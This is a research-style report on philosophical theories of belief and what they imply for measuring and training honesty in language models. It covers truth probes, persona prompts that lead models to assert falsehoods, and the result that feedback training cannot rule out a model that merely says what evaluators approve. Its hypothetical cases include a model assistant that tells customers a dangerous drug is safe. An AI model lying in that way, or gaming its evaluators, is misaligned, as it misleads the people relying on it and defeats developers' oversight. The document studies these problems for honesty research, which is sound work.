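# Theories of Belief and the Honesty of Language Models

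## What honesty requires of a language model

A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers try to train these models to be honest, and researchers test how honest they are. Honesty here means that what a speaker states matches what it believes, so anyone who trains or tests for it has to assume something about what a language model believes. Philosophers disagree about what belief is, even in people. Three of their accounts (dispositionalism, representationalism and interpretivism) can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and so to different views of what honesty training does.

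### How a model comes to answer questions

A modern language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information. In post-training, which includes honesty training, developers refine the base model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

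Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next words in a text, whoever wrote them and whether or not they are true. A base model therefore learns to continue both an astronomer's lecture and a flat-earther's blog post. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares such a model to an author who has to understand the psychology of every character in a story, and calls these characters personas. It describes post-training as refining one persona, the Assistant, the helpful character that replies to users in a chat.

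A model can still take on the other personas. Developers usually begin a conversation with a standing instruction, called a system prompt, and changing it can bring out a different persona. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, the models replied that the landing was real. The same models, with unchanged weights, replied that the government had filmed it on a secret Hollywood set when they were instructed to be a staunch conspiracy theorist.

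As a network processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and search for patterns. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true. To build a probe for truth, researchers run true and false sentences through the model, record the activations, and fit the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. Such probes work well enough on simple facts that an early paper on them was titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (recounted in Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). It is harder to establish whether a probe finds anything that should be called a belief.

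### Statement, belief and truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. This need not involve conscious thought. Most adults believe that they have heads, though few are thinking about it at any given moment. People believe propositions, which are the contents that sentences express, so a German sentence and an English sentence with the same meaning express the same belief. Unlike a desire, a belief is mistaken when it does not match the world.

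An assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true and vouches for. An actor who delivers a line makes a statement but, on most views, asserts nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models hold beliefs or make assertions. Some researchers prefer standards of truthfulness that do not depend on belief. The definitions below assume that models hold beliefs and make assertions in some form.

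Honesty depends on whether what a speaker states on a question (S) matches what the speaker believes about it (B), while accuracy depends on whether B matches the truth (T). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Adding a referee who wants one side to win extends the example to four cases. In each case, the linesman has signalled offside and the referee believes it.

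| Case | S: the referee's call | B: the referee's belief | T: the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | offside | offside | offside |
| Honest and wrong | offside | offside | onside |
| Lying | onside | offside | offside |
| Accidentally true lie | onside | offside | onside |

Someone who checks the calls against a video replay sees only S and T. Friedl and colleagues call agreement between these two truthfulness. The check passes both the honest referee who was right and the liar whose call happened to be correct, but it fails the honest referee whom the linesman misled. Philosophers know this kind of lucky liar from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

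Models can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored a set of models, now old, on both. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B (64.38% against 50.12%) but less honest (56.18% against 60.09%). The MASK benchmark separates S, B and T in the same way.

Beliefs often come in degrees, and then S needs something more definite to match. Friedl and colleagues settle this by asking for the speaker's best guess. If a question concerns the value of some variable Y, the answer y is honest when

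$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid x) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y},$$

where Pr_A is probability according to the speaker's own picture of the world and x is what the speaker has observed. A weather model that gives rain 40%, sun 35% and fog 25% is honest by this rule if it answers "rain", although it takes rain to be less likely than not. The rule fits the question "What is your best guess?" Friedl and colleagues say that other readings, such as a request for the speaker's degree of confidence, would need other definitions.

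Machine learning researchers also use "honesty" in at least two other senses. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses it to mean calibration, so that a model reporting 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. This standard compares stated confidence with success rate and does not involve B. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), "epistemic honesty" means restraint in asserting things under uncertainty, so a model can be right most of the time and still lack it. Both properties are useful, but a model could have either one and still state the opposite of what it believes on important questions.

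### Lies and the intent to deceive

The most widely accepted definition of a lie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Philosophers have disputed every part, especially the last. Suppose a witness gives false testimony because the defendant's friends would otherwise kill him, but the evidence is so overwhelming that he expects nobody in court to believe him. Some philosophers say he is still lying. Don Fallis holds that asserting what one believes to be false is enough for lying, while Thomas Carson's test is whether the speaker has guaranteed that the statement is true. Defenders of the older definition reply that the witness does intend to deceive, or that testimony given out of fear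 isn't a real assertion.

The dispute over whether lying requires an intent to deceive matters for language models because an intention is one more mental state to establish, and it is no easier to find than a belief. Work on lie detection tends not to require this intent. For example, von Klinski and colleagues start from Fallis's definition, on which stating something one believes to be false is sufficient for lying. In this report, "lie" has that sense unless an intent to deceive is added explicitly.

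The shorter definition leaves out some bad conduct. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truly, that he has been ill for a fortnight, and doesn't mention their date the night before. Mary has misled John without lying. Her statement (S) agrees with her belief (B), so she is honest in this narrow sense, though not candid. A speaker may also assert something without any view on whether it is true. Carson counts this as a lie. The definition in terms of believed falsehood does not, but the statement still cannot count as honest, because the speaker has no belief for it to agree with. A model may be in this position when it gives a fluent answer to a question on which it has no settled view.

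### What belief is and what shows it

All these definitions depend on B, which raises two separate questions: what a belief consists in, and what counts as evidence that a speaker has it. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to say the opposite, so his public statements were poor evidence of what he believed. That leaves open what his belief consisted in. It could have been what he would have said in safer times, something stored in his head, or the interpretation that made most sense of his conduct.

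Dispositionalism is the view that a belief is a pattern of dispositions to speak, act and reason in the ways typical of someone who holds it. For example, someone who believes it will rain tends to say so when asked, take an umbrella if they dislike getting wet, and be surprised by a clear sky.

Representationalism is the view that believing something means having an internal state that carries that content and plays the right role in the system. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and tells his daughter days later, on this view a stored representation of what he read helped cause the remark.

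Interpretivism, or interpretationism, is the view that to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it, given one's behaviour and situation. On this view, if Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, she counts as believing that a hurricane may be coming because attributing that belief to her captures a pattern in what she does.

The accounts differ over what belief consists in, but a defender of one can use evidence associated with the others. A dispositionalist may use a probe. If some pattern of activations reliably predicts how a model will answer and act across many situations, finding it is a quick way to learn about the model's dispositions. A representationalist also needs behavioural evidence. Williams and colleagues note that researchers often discover what an internal component does by altering it and watching the model's output change. A dispositionalist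 takes behaviour that fits a belief to be a manifestation of the belief, while a representationalist takes it to be "merely an outward sign", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief.

A successful probe therefore does not show that representationalism is right, and it may not even show what the model believes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on texts from situations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every such text the true answer is also the expected answer, so the training labels fit a detector of either one equally well. The two differ only when the task calls for deception, and there the better a probe detects one, the worse it detects the other. The paper also reports that researchers can still decode the truth from the activations in those deceptive settings. It claims only that the truth is decodable,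 and a fact can be decodable from a network's activations even if nothing in the network uses it.

### Four requirements on an account of belief

Honesty training aims to change a model so that S agrees with B. An account of belief can support that aim only if it meets four requirements, which concern independence, mixed cases, ownership and direction.

Independence comes first because everything else depends on it. The account must determine B without relying on the statement being judged. If saying something were enough to show that a model believed it, S would always match B and no model could lie. The account can use other statements. von Klinski and colleagues put each question to the default assistant five times, with no incentive to lie, and treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief. They then compare it with what the model says in character. The two answers come from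 different conversations, so the belief is not inferred from the statement being judged. However, they kept only the questions that the default assistant answered correctly, to study knowledge the models clearly had, so B equals T throughout their data. A probe that tracked the facts would therefore earn the same score as one that tracked the model's beliefs.

An account of belief also has to give a verdict in mixed cases, or a principled reason for saying that the model has no belief. Mixed cases are likely in language models, because von Klinski and colleagues cite findings that the internal representations of truth depend on context and can drift far during a conversation. A developer who wants to reward honest answers must still decide which answers are honest. "No belief" is an acceptable verdict if the account explains why there is no belief to find, as when two incompatible interpretations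 of a speaker are equally good. It is not justified merely because nobody can tell what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model takes to be true. Better instruments may remove that ignorance, but where the model has no belief, it is sensible to leave the question out of the training data or teach the model to say that it has no view.

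Whether a statement is a lie also depends on whose beliefs count. When the conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was faked, the relevant beliefs could be those of the character, the Assistant, or the network that produces both. Von Klinski and colleagues choose the Assistant's, which makes the statement a lie, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever caused it. They grant that such replies are not clear examples of deception. Marks and colleagues find it sensible to speak of characters' beliefs but possibly fraught to ascribe beliefs to the network itself. Judged by his own beliefs, the conspiracy theorist is sincere. The choice determines what training should penalise. If only the Assistant's beliefs counted, with no exception for fiction, every villain's false line in a story the model writes would be a lie. But a model judged by the beliefs of whichever character is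 speaking could escape any charge of lying by changing character.

The requirement of direction concerns how training closes a gap between S and B. Suppose a model believes that a drug is dangerous but tells users that it is safe. Training might lead the model to say that the drug is dangerous, or it might lead the model to believe that the drug is safe. Either way S and B now agree, but in the second case the model has become less accurate and its users are no better off. Only the first change makes the model honest about what it already believed. If an account of honesty treated the two changes alike, a developer could meet its requirements by teaching the model falsehoods. The risk is real because post-training adjusts the weights that produce everything the model does, and Marks and colleagues list beliefs among the traits of the Assistant that post-training refines.

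Friedl and colleagues show why developers cannot avoid the problem simply by rewarding correct answers. Developers cannot observe a system's beliefs, so they reward answers that they judge to be true. A sufficiently capable system with enough information can earn this reward by answering honestly, but a system that has learned to say whatever its evaluators would approve earns the same reward. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead, and the difference appears only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. They prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour, and is indifferent between equally capable systems, can be certain to produce the honest one. A theory of belief can still use the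 difference in what the two systems would say about the subtle bugs, even when that difference does not appear in the training data.

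## Dispositionalism: belief as a pattern of dispositions

A system's dispositions include what it would say about bugs that nobody has yet shown it. A disposition is a readiness to do something under a certain condition. For example, salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is nothing more than a cluster of dispositions.

### From behaviourism to liberal dispositionalism

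The modern view begins with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argued against the idea that the mind is a ghost inside the machinery of the body. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, Ryle wrote, readily says so and objects when others deny it, but also skates warily, shudders and dwells on possible disasters. Imagining a disaster isn't outward behaviour, so the example fits poorly with the usual reading of Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about outward behaviour can in principle replace talk about minds. Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, therefore counts Ryle as a wavering first advocate of his own broader view, though he admits that this is somewhat optimistic.

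In 1957, Roderick Chisholm raised a problem for behaviourism. Geronimo may believe that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in 25 minutes, but he will go there only if he wants to pick her up and knows the way. Any list of what a believer does therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which behaviourists hoped to do without. A person can also hold a belief without showing it in their behaviour, like the Muscovite who hid his view of Stalin's purges, or a paralysed person who expects rain but doesn't fetch an umbrella.

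Liberal dispositionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, respond by giving up the attempt to translate belief into behaviour. They allow a description of a belief to mention other mental states, and they count private episodes as well as public ones. The Muscovite believes that the purges are wrong partly because he condemns them in silent inner speech. As a result, the account no longer helps to show that the mind is wholly physical, which was a large part of its original appeal.

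Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions into behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive ones. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the behavioural dispositions include saying so when asked and going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there. Cognitive dispositions lead to other mental states, such as the conclusion that there is beer in the house. He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of assent isn't enough, because people sometimes feel it towards sentences they don't understand.

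Personality traits work the same way. An extravert is someone who acts, feels and thinks as extraverts typically do. Something in the brain explains these tendencies, but a being with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel uses "superficialism" for any view on which having a property depends entirely on fairly easily observed facts. He counts facts about conscious experience as well as behaviour as superficial, but not facts about brain states or low-level architecture.

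### Exceptions and in-between cases

Someone can hold a belief and still not behave as its stereotype describes. If Joe is stingy, he may not offer his beer to a thirsty guest, and he may even deny that he has any, but it would be odd to conclude that he doesn't know about the beer. Schwitzgebel therefore takes every disposition in a stereotype to hold only *ceteris paribus*, or all else being equal. Joe will agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to answer and has not decided to lie. Scientific generalisations have similar exceptions, as when a river that normally erodes the outer bank at a bend stops doing so because it is frozen.

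If one of these unstated conditions fails, the departure from the stereotype is excused and doesn't count against the belief. If Joe denies having beer with no motive to lie, no misunderstanding and no gunman beside him, his departure is unexcused, and he probably doesn't realise the beer is there. Excused departures tend to be limited to narrow circumstances, so Joe goes back to acting like a believer once the gunman leaves. Schwitzgebel considers making this a general test, but decides it only spells out what "all else being equal" already meant. He doubts that any set of rules could replace practised judgement about how far a departure spreads and how much it matters.

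Unexcused departures give rise to in-between cases. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. She is quite sure of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60% confident. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is between believing and not believing, and that someone who knew all her dispositions would have nothing left to discover about whether she believes it. He doesn't credit her with two contradictory beliefs because, as he argues in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), nobody can match two opposed patterns at once, just as nobody can be both an extravert and an introvert.

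Someone whose actions don't match their words is therefore not always lying. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. They don't fully believe what they say, but they don't believe it's false either. A model that says one thing and does another may likewise be inconsistent rather than dishonest.

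### The case for superficialism

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments appeals to intuitions about cases. Suppose an alien whose internal architecture is as unlike ours as possible sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils in horror, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who does. Now suppose that a creature built much like us has none of these tendencies, and not because something is masking them. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous and that the second creature doesn't. When only some of the dispositions are present, people hesitate or disagree. Their judgements follow the dispositions even when the architecture varies, and he explains this by saying that belief consists in the dispositions. But people might follow the dispositions only because they are the best available evidence of belief, as a doctor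 relies on symptoms to diagnose a disease.

In his pragmatic argument, Schwitzgebel says that people care what others believe because they want to know what others will do, feel and infer. Architecture matters to them only so far as it supports these things. A word should pick out what its users care about unless there is a good theoretical reason for it to do otherwise, so "belief" should pick out the dispositions. Schwitzgebel imagines that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different architecture, only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that word would be more useful because they could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing their architecture.

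The argument carries over fairly well to honesty. A developer who asks whether a model is honest largely wants to know whether its statements are a good guide to how it will reason and act. Developers have more reason than friends to look at the architecture, because a model may behave differently after testing. The argument allows this, since they are looking at the architecture to predict future behaviour.

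Schwitzgebel's scientific argument is a reply to the charge that a serious theory of belief has to describe the underlying mechanism. He argues that a general theory of belief should be able to cover aliens and AI systems. Their architecture may differ from ours in detail, and a definition that relied on those details would exclude them whatever else was true of them. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) adds that representationalists have trouble specifying which stored representation governs a given action, which of many nearly redundant representations a person has stored, and how beliefs change gradually. The argument from aliens works best against accounts tied to human biology, because a representationalist who describes the role of a representation abstractly enough can cover aliens too.

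The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that dispositionalists describe a pattern without explaining it. If believing that there is beer in the fridge involves a stored representation, then retrieving that representation explains why someone walks to the kitchen. A store of representations would also explain why people can generally say what they can believe, since speech and belief would both draw on it. A critic can add that a disposition alone doesn't cause anything. A fragile glass breaks because something hits it and because of its molecular structure.

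Schwitzgebel answers that we can still truly say the glass broke because it was fragile, so "because" need not refer to a hidden item that caused the break. He grants that describing the underlying mechanism makes an explanation better when that is possible, but he thinks there is little evidence that believing P generally involves an internal representation of P. Insisting on one is like insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", on the grounds that extraversion would otherwise have no explanation. He allows that there could be a representation behind every belief, but he declines to define belief in terms of it.

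It isn't clear how much this reply depends on our present ignorance of the mechanism behind belief. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the architectural structure that a person has when they hold a given belief. His later comparison with extraversion suggests that he wouldn't need to, because finding a structure underlying extraversion would not change what extraversion is. The later position is safer for language models, because researchers can record their activations in full and might find such a structure. The objection still has some force. Dispositions may be enough for developers to identify beliefs, but developers also need to predict how training will affect those beliefs, and knowing the mechanism helps with that.

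### Belief without consciousness

Phenomenal dispositions make language models a difficult case. On Schwitzgebel's view, something with no conscious experience could be an in-between believer at best, and he expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. People will still want to talk about what a model thinks. For this purpose he introduces belief*, which keeps the behavioural dispositions, together with any cognitive ones that can be defined through behaviour, and drops the requirement of consciousness. A language model believes* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

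- It consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, such as an answer that P supports.
- It rarely denies P or what plainly follows from P, and rarely professes ignorance of it.
- When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim Q that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier.
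- These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against P.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a "narrow" dispositionalism that defines belief by behavioural and cognitive dispositions alone. The paper concludes that, on this view, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs.

Research on honesty can use belief* whether we call the state belief or belief*. Suppose a model treats a drug as dangerous whenever it draws up a treatment plan, but tells a customer that the drug is safe. The customer is misled in the same way whether or not the model feels anything. To compare the statement with B, a developer needs a state that normally guides what the model says, infers and does, and belief* is such a state. Using belief* also lowers the risk of anthropomorphism, which Friedl and colleagues mention as a reason why ascribing beliefs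 to AI is controversial. But it excludes private evidence, such as the Muscovite's inner speech.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel applied his conditions to language models and found that the models met them for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then reasoned to cobalt in the same reply.

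More recent models are a good deal more coherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula was

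$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where a_j = 1 means that the model says yes, logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted to the data. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The restriction matters, since with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any behaviour at all.

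For highly capable models, the value of z inferred from some answers predicted the rest well. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they rank cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores for weaker models were much lower. On questions like these, Schwitzgebel's general 2025 verdict no longer holds for the best models. But the experiment used one-off decisions, so it provides little evidence on whether models meet his stability condition, which a model could still fail by giving way to a persistent user.

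### A formal definition

Computer scientists have also put the behavioural idea into formal terms. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and two co-authors did so in 2023, in a definition that Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. An agent accepts a proposition φ if it acts as though it were certain that φ is true. It believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. Write a for what the agent does, and a_φ and a_¬φ for what it would do on observing that φ is true or false. The agent then believes φ when

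$$a = a_{\varphi} \quad\text{and}\quad a \neq a_{\neg\varphi}.$$

Schwitzgebel's example of a nursing robot fits this definition. Someone moves the pills out of the second drawer while the robot is away. At pill time the robot rolls to that drawer, as it would if it had just seen the pills there, and it would have gone elsewhere if it had seen the drawer empty. So it falsely believes the pills are still there. The definition also rules out believing both φ and not-φ, because a would have to equal a_¬φ and differ from it. If the agent would do the same thing whether it had seen φ or not-φ, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it believes φ.

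The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" in a different sense, contrasting it with belief. A couple planning to build a house might budget as if every bill will be as high as possible, without believing that it will be. In Bratman's sense, they accept the high figure for the purpose of planning. Someone who applied the 2023 definition to the budget alone would conclude that they believe the bills will be that high, so the definition has to cover more of an agent's behaviour than a single task.

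Under this definition, a system can believe the opposite of what it says. Suppose that a sales assistant built on a language model calls a drug safe. If it would call the drug safe whatever it had observed, we can't infer its belief from the statement. But if it calls dangerous drugs safe and safe drugs dangerous, then it is acting just as it would if it had observed that this drug was dangerous, so it believes that the drug is dangerous.

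Tests that use only questions and answers lose this advantage. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat coherent belief as a behavioural trait and cite belief* in support. They ask a model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answers yes to the first two is coherent if it also answers yes to the third. They acknowledge that question-answering gives a narrow view of a model's beliefs. The problem is more serious for honesty, because beliefs inferred from a model's answers are not independent of those answers, and a careful liar would also pass the coherence test. Schwitzgebel similarly criticises psychologists' questionnaires for recording what people say rather than how they generally act.

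### Lies as excused departures

Joe's denial that he has beer can be a lie only if he believes he has some. On the dispositional account, the denial counts against that belief unless something excuses it, and the excuse here is that he has decided to lie. But deciding to lie means deciding to say something he believes to be false. So we can't excuse the denial without already knowing what Joe believes, which is what the excuse was supposed to help us determine.

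Schwitzgebel's general answer to charges of circularity is that describing one belief by mentioning others is circular only for someone who wants to translate all talk of belief into other terms, and he doesn't want to do that. This answers Chisholm's objection, but it doesn't fully answer the charge here, because the excuse refers to the very belief in question.

Appealing to the whole pattern does avoid the circularity if we describe the excuse more carefully. We first set aside Joe's denial and consider the rest of his behavior. He heads for the fridge once his guest has gone, doesn't buy beer when he goes shopping, and tells his wife that there is plenty. This is enough to show that he believes there is beer. He also has a motive for hiding it from guests, which we can establish from his stinginess on other occasions without assuming anything about the fridge. The motive explains why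 he departs from the pattern only in front of thirsty visitors. We can then excuse the denial and call it a lie, without having used it as evidence or assumed the belief at the start.

The test for lying has to include motive, because containment alone would make Geraldine count as a liar. Her denials are also confined to certain situations, but they are sincere and vary with her mood. A person's private thoughts can help to distinguish the two cases. With a model, the developer has to vary the model's incentives. If it calls the drug safe only when its instructions reward sales, and still treats the drug as dangerous in its plans, there is good reason to call the statement a lie. If its answers change with irrelevant changes of wording, the model is more like Geraldine. Many real cases will be less clear, and Schwitzgebel's reliance on practised judgement is awkward for anyone who has to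 label thousands of training examples.

### The speaker who always denies it

The method needs evidence from behaviour other than the denial. Imagine a speaker who denies p in every context, even to friends and with nothing to gain. If the speaker acts on p, as Joe would by going to the fridge whenever he wanted a beer, the rest of the pattern may still support the belief. But suppose the speaker's actions provide no evidence of the belief either.

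Liberal dispositionalism still leaves room for a human liar of this kind. Schwitzgebel discusses Hilary Putnam's super-spartans, imaginary people who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs, and Galen Strawson's weather watchers, imaginary beings who have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. Both have the right inner dispositions and an excuse for the missing behaviour. A person who silently thinks "p" and is determined never to let it show would be lying whenever they denied it.

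A model that has only beliefs* has no such private life, so only a difference in its actual or possible behaviour can make its denials lies. It may deny in every conversation that the drug is dangerous, yet leave the drug out of every treatment plan. Or it may have had a motive for denial in every situation so far, but be disposed to admit the danger if the motive disappeared. It can have this disposition even if the motive never disappears, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. The model that reverses its reports is harder to judge. If it always uses "safe" for dangerous drugs, with everyone and for every purpose, it may simply mean "dangerous" by "safe", in which case its reports are true. To call them lies, we would need to find it using "safe" in the ordinary sense elsewhere.

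If there is no such difference, and the model would under all conditions speak, infer and plan as if p were false, the dispositionalist should say that it believes* that p is false. Its denials of p are then honest, though mistaken if p is true. A representationalist may reply that the model could still store p internally, where a probe might find it. But calling that information a belief would not serve the purposes for which people ascribe beliefs, because it would never affect anything the model said or did. The dispositionalist's answer is reasonable but hard to apply in practice, because no finite set of tests can rule out a motive that happened to be present in all of them.

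### Dispositionalism and the four requirements

Dispositionalism meets the requirement of independence when a model's other behaviour is enough to establish what it believes, without counting the statement being judged. Smolin and Wilder already do something similar when they hold back some of a model's answers and predict them from the others. A developer could compare a suspicious statement with such a prediction. A large gap would show that the statement departs from the pattern, but the developer would still have to find out whether a motive explains it. If a test uses only direct answers, or the model denies p under all conditions, there is no independent evidence to compare the statement with.

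The account does better on mixed cases, because it treats being in between believing and not believing as a fact about the model rather than a gap in our knowledge. But for Schwitzgebel, which dispositions matter most depends on the purpose of the question, so two developers who agree on all the facts about a model may disagree about whether to ascribe the belief, though they at least have to say what they want the ascription for.

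Dispositionalism helps least in deciding who or what holds a belief. It defines what it takes for something to have a belief, but a network is disposed to call the Moon landing real as the Assistant and fake as a conspiracy theorist. One could treat the instructions to play a conspiracy theorist as an excuse for departing from the usual pattern, or treat the two characters as separate believers, and the idea of a disposition doesn't settle the choice. The problem also arises without characters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

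The requirement of direction is harder to meet than it looks, because what a model says when asked is one of the dispositions that make up its belief. Training a model to call the dangerous drug dangerous therefore changes S and, slightly, B as well. The two kinds of training still affect the model's other dispositions differently. If the model becomes honest, its plans and inferences still treat the drug as dangerous, and its statements now agree with them. If it has learned a falsehood, it starts to include the drug in treatment plans and stops inferring that patients need a warning. Developers can see the difference only if they test those plans and inferences before and after training, as well as the answers they reward.

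## Representationalism: belief as an internal state

A representationalist would look for a state inside the model to find out what it believes about a drug. *AI Wellbeing* calls this state a "representational vehicle", which physically carries the content of the belief as ink carries the message of a written note.

### The language of thought and the belief box

Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner language whose sentences are physical structures in the brain. These sentences, like English ones, are made of parts that keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. This would explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

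An inner sentence is a belief only if the system uses it in a certain way. Someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects it both represent that it will rain, but they use that representation differently. Philosophers often describe this difference with boxes. A system reasons from the sentences in its "belief box" and acts as if they were true, whereas it tries to make the sentences in its "desire box" true. A sentence is in the belief box if it plays the role of a belief, so the boxes don't have to be places in the head.

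Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the distinction matters for AI. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so researchers need to know the whole proposition. They also need to know whether the proposition is a goal, a belief or something the model is supposing for the sake of argument. A model that writes a villain's speech presumably represents many claims it doesn't believe.

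Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs, which people keep while they are asleep, from active judgements. In a neural network, the weights would encode the standing beliefs, and the activations would encode the judgements the network is making at the moment. He doesn't think a system needs Fodor's inner language to have beliefs. A map can show a bridge in the wrong place without containing any sentences.

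### What gives a state its content

If a belief about rain is an internal state, something has to make that state about rain. Fred Dretske's answer starts from information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise his 1981 account: in suitable background conditions, a state carries the information that p when

$$\Pr(p \mid \text{state}) = 1.$$

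This account can't explain false beliefs, since a state that guarantees p can't occur when p is false. Dretske therefore tied a state's content to the information it carries by the end of a learning period. After that, the state can occur when p is false, and then it misrepresents the world.

Ruth Millikan (1984) explained content by function instead. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. In the same way, a mental state has the content that explains why evolution kept the mechanism that produces it. For example, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and this state helped earlier toads catch more flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the state represents flies or just small, dark, moving objects, because these were usually the same things in a toad's surroundings.

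Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do for a language model what natural selection did for toads, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. Unlike genetic mutation, training doesn't make changes at random, but they see no reason this should matter to Millikan's theory.

The toad's problem also applies to language models. In Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer who labels code, the engineer called a program correct during training exactly when it was correct, so the model's training history alone doesn't determine whether its internal state represents the code's correctness or the engineer's verdict. If it represents the engineer's verdict, a developer who reads the state doesn't learn whether the model believes that the code is correct.

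How the model uses a state can help show what the state represents. Chalmers distinguishes information, which concerns what causes a state, from use, which concerns what the state causes, and notes that theories of content increasingly appeal to both. If the model uses its state to predict whether a program will crash, and not only to predict the engineer's grade, that is a reason to think the state represents correctness.

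### A belief that the liar keeps inside

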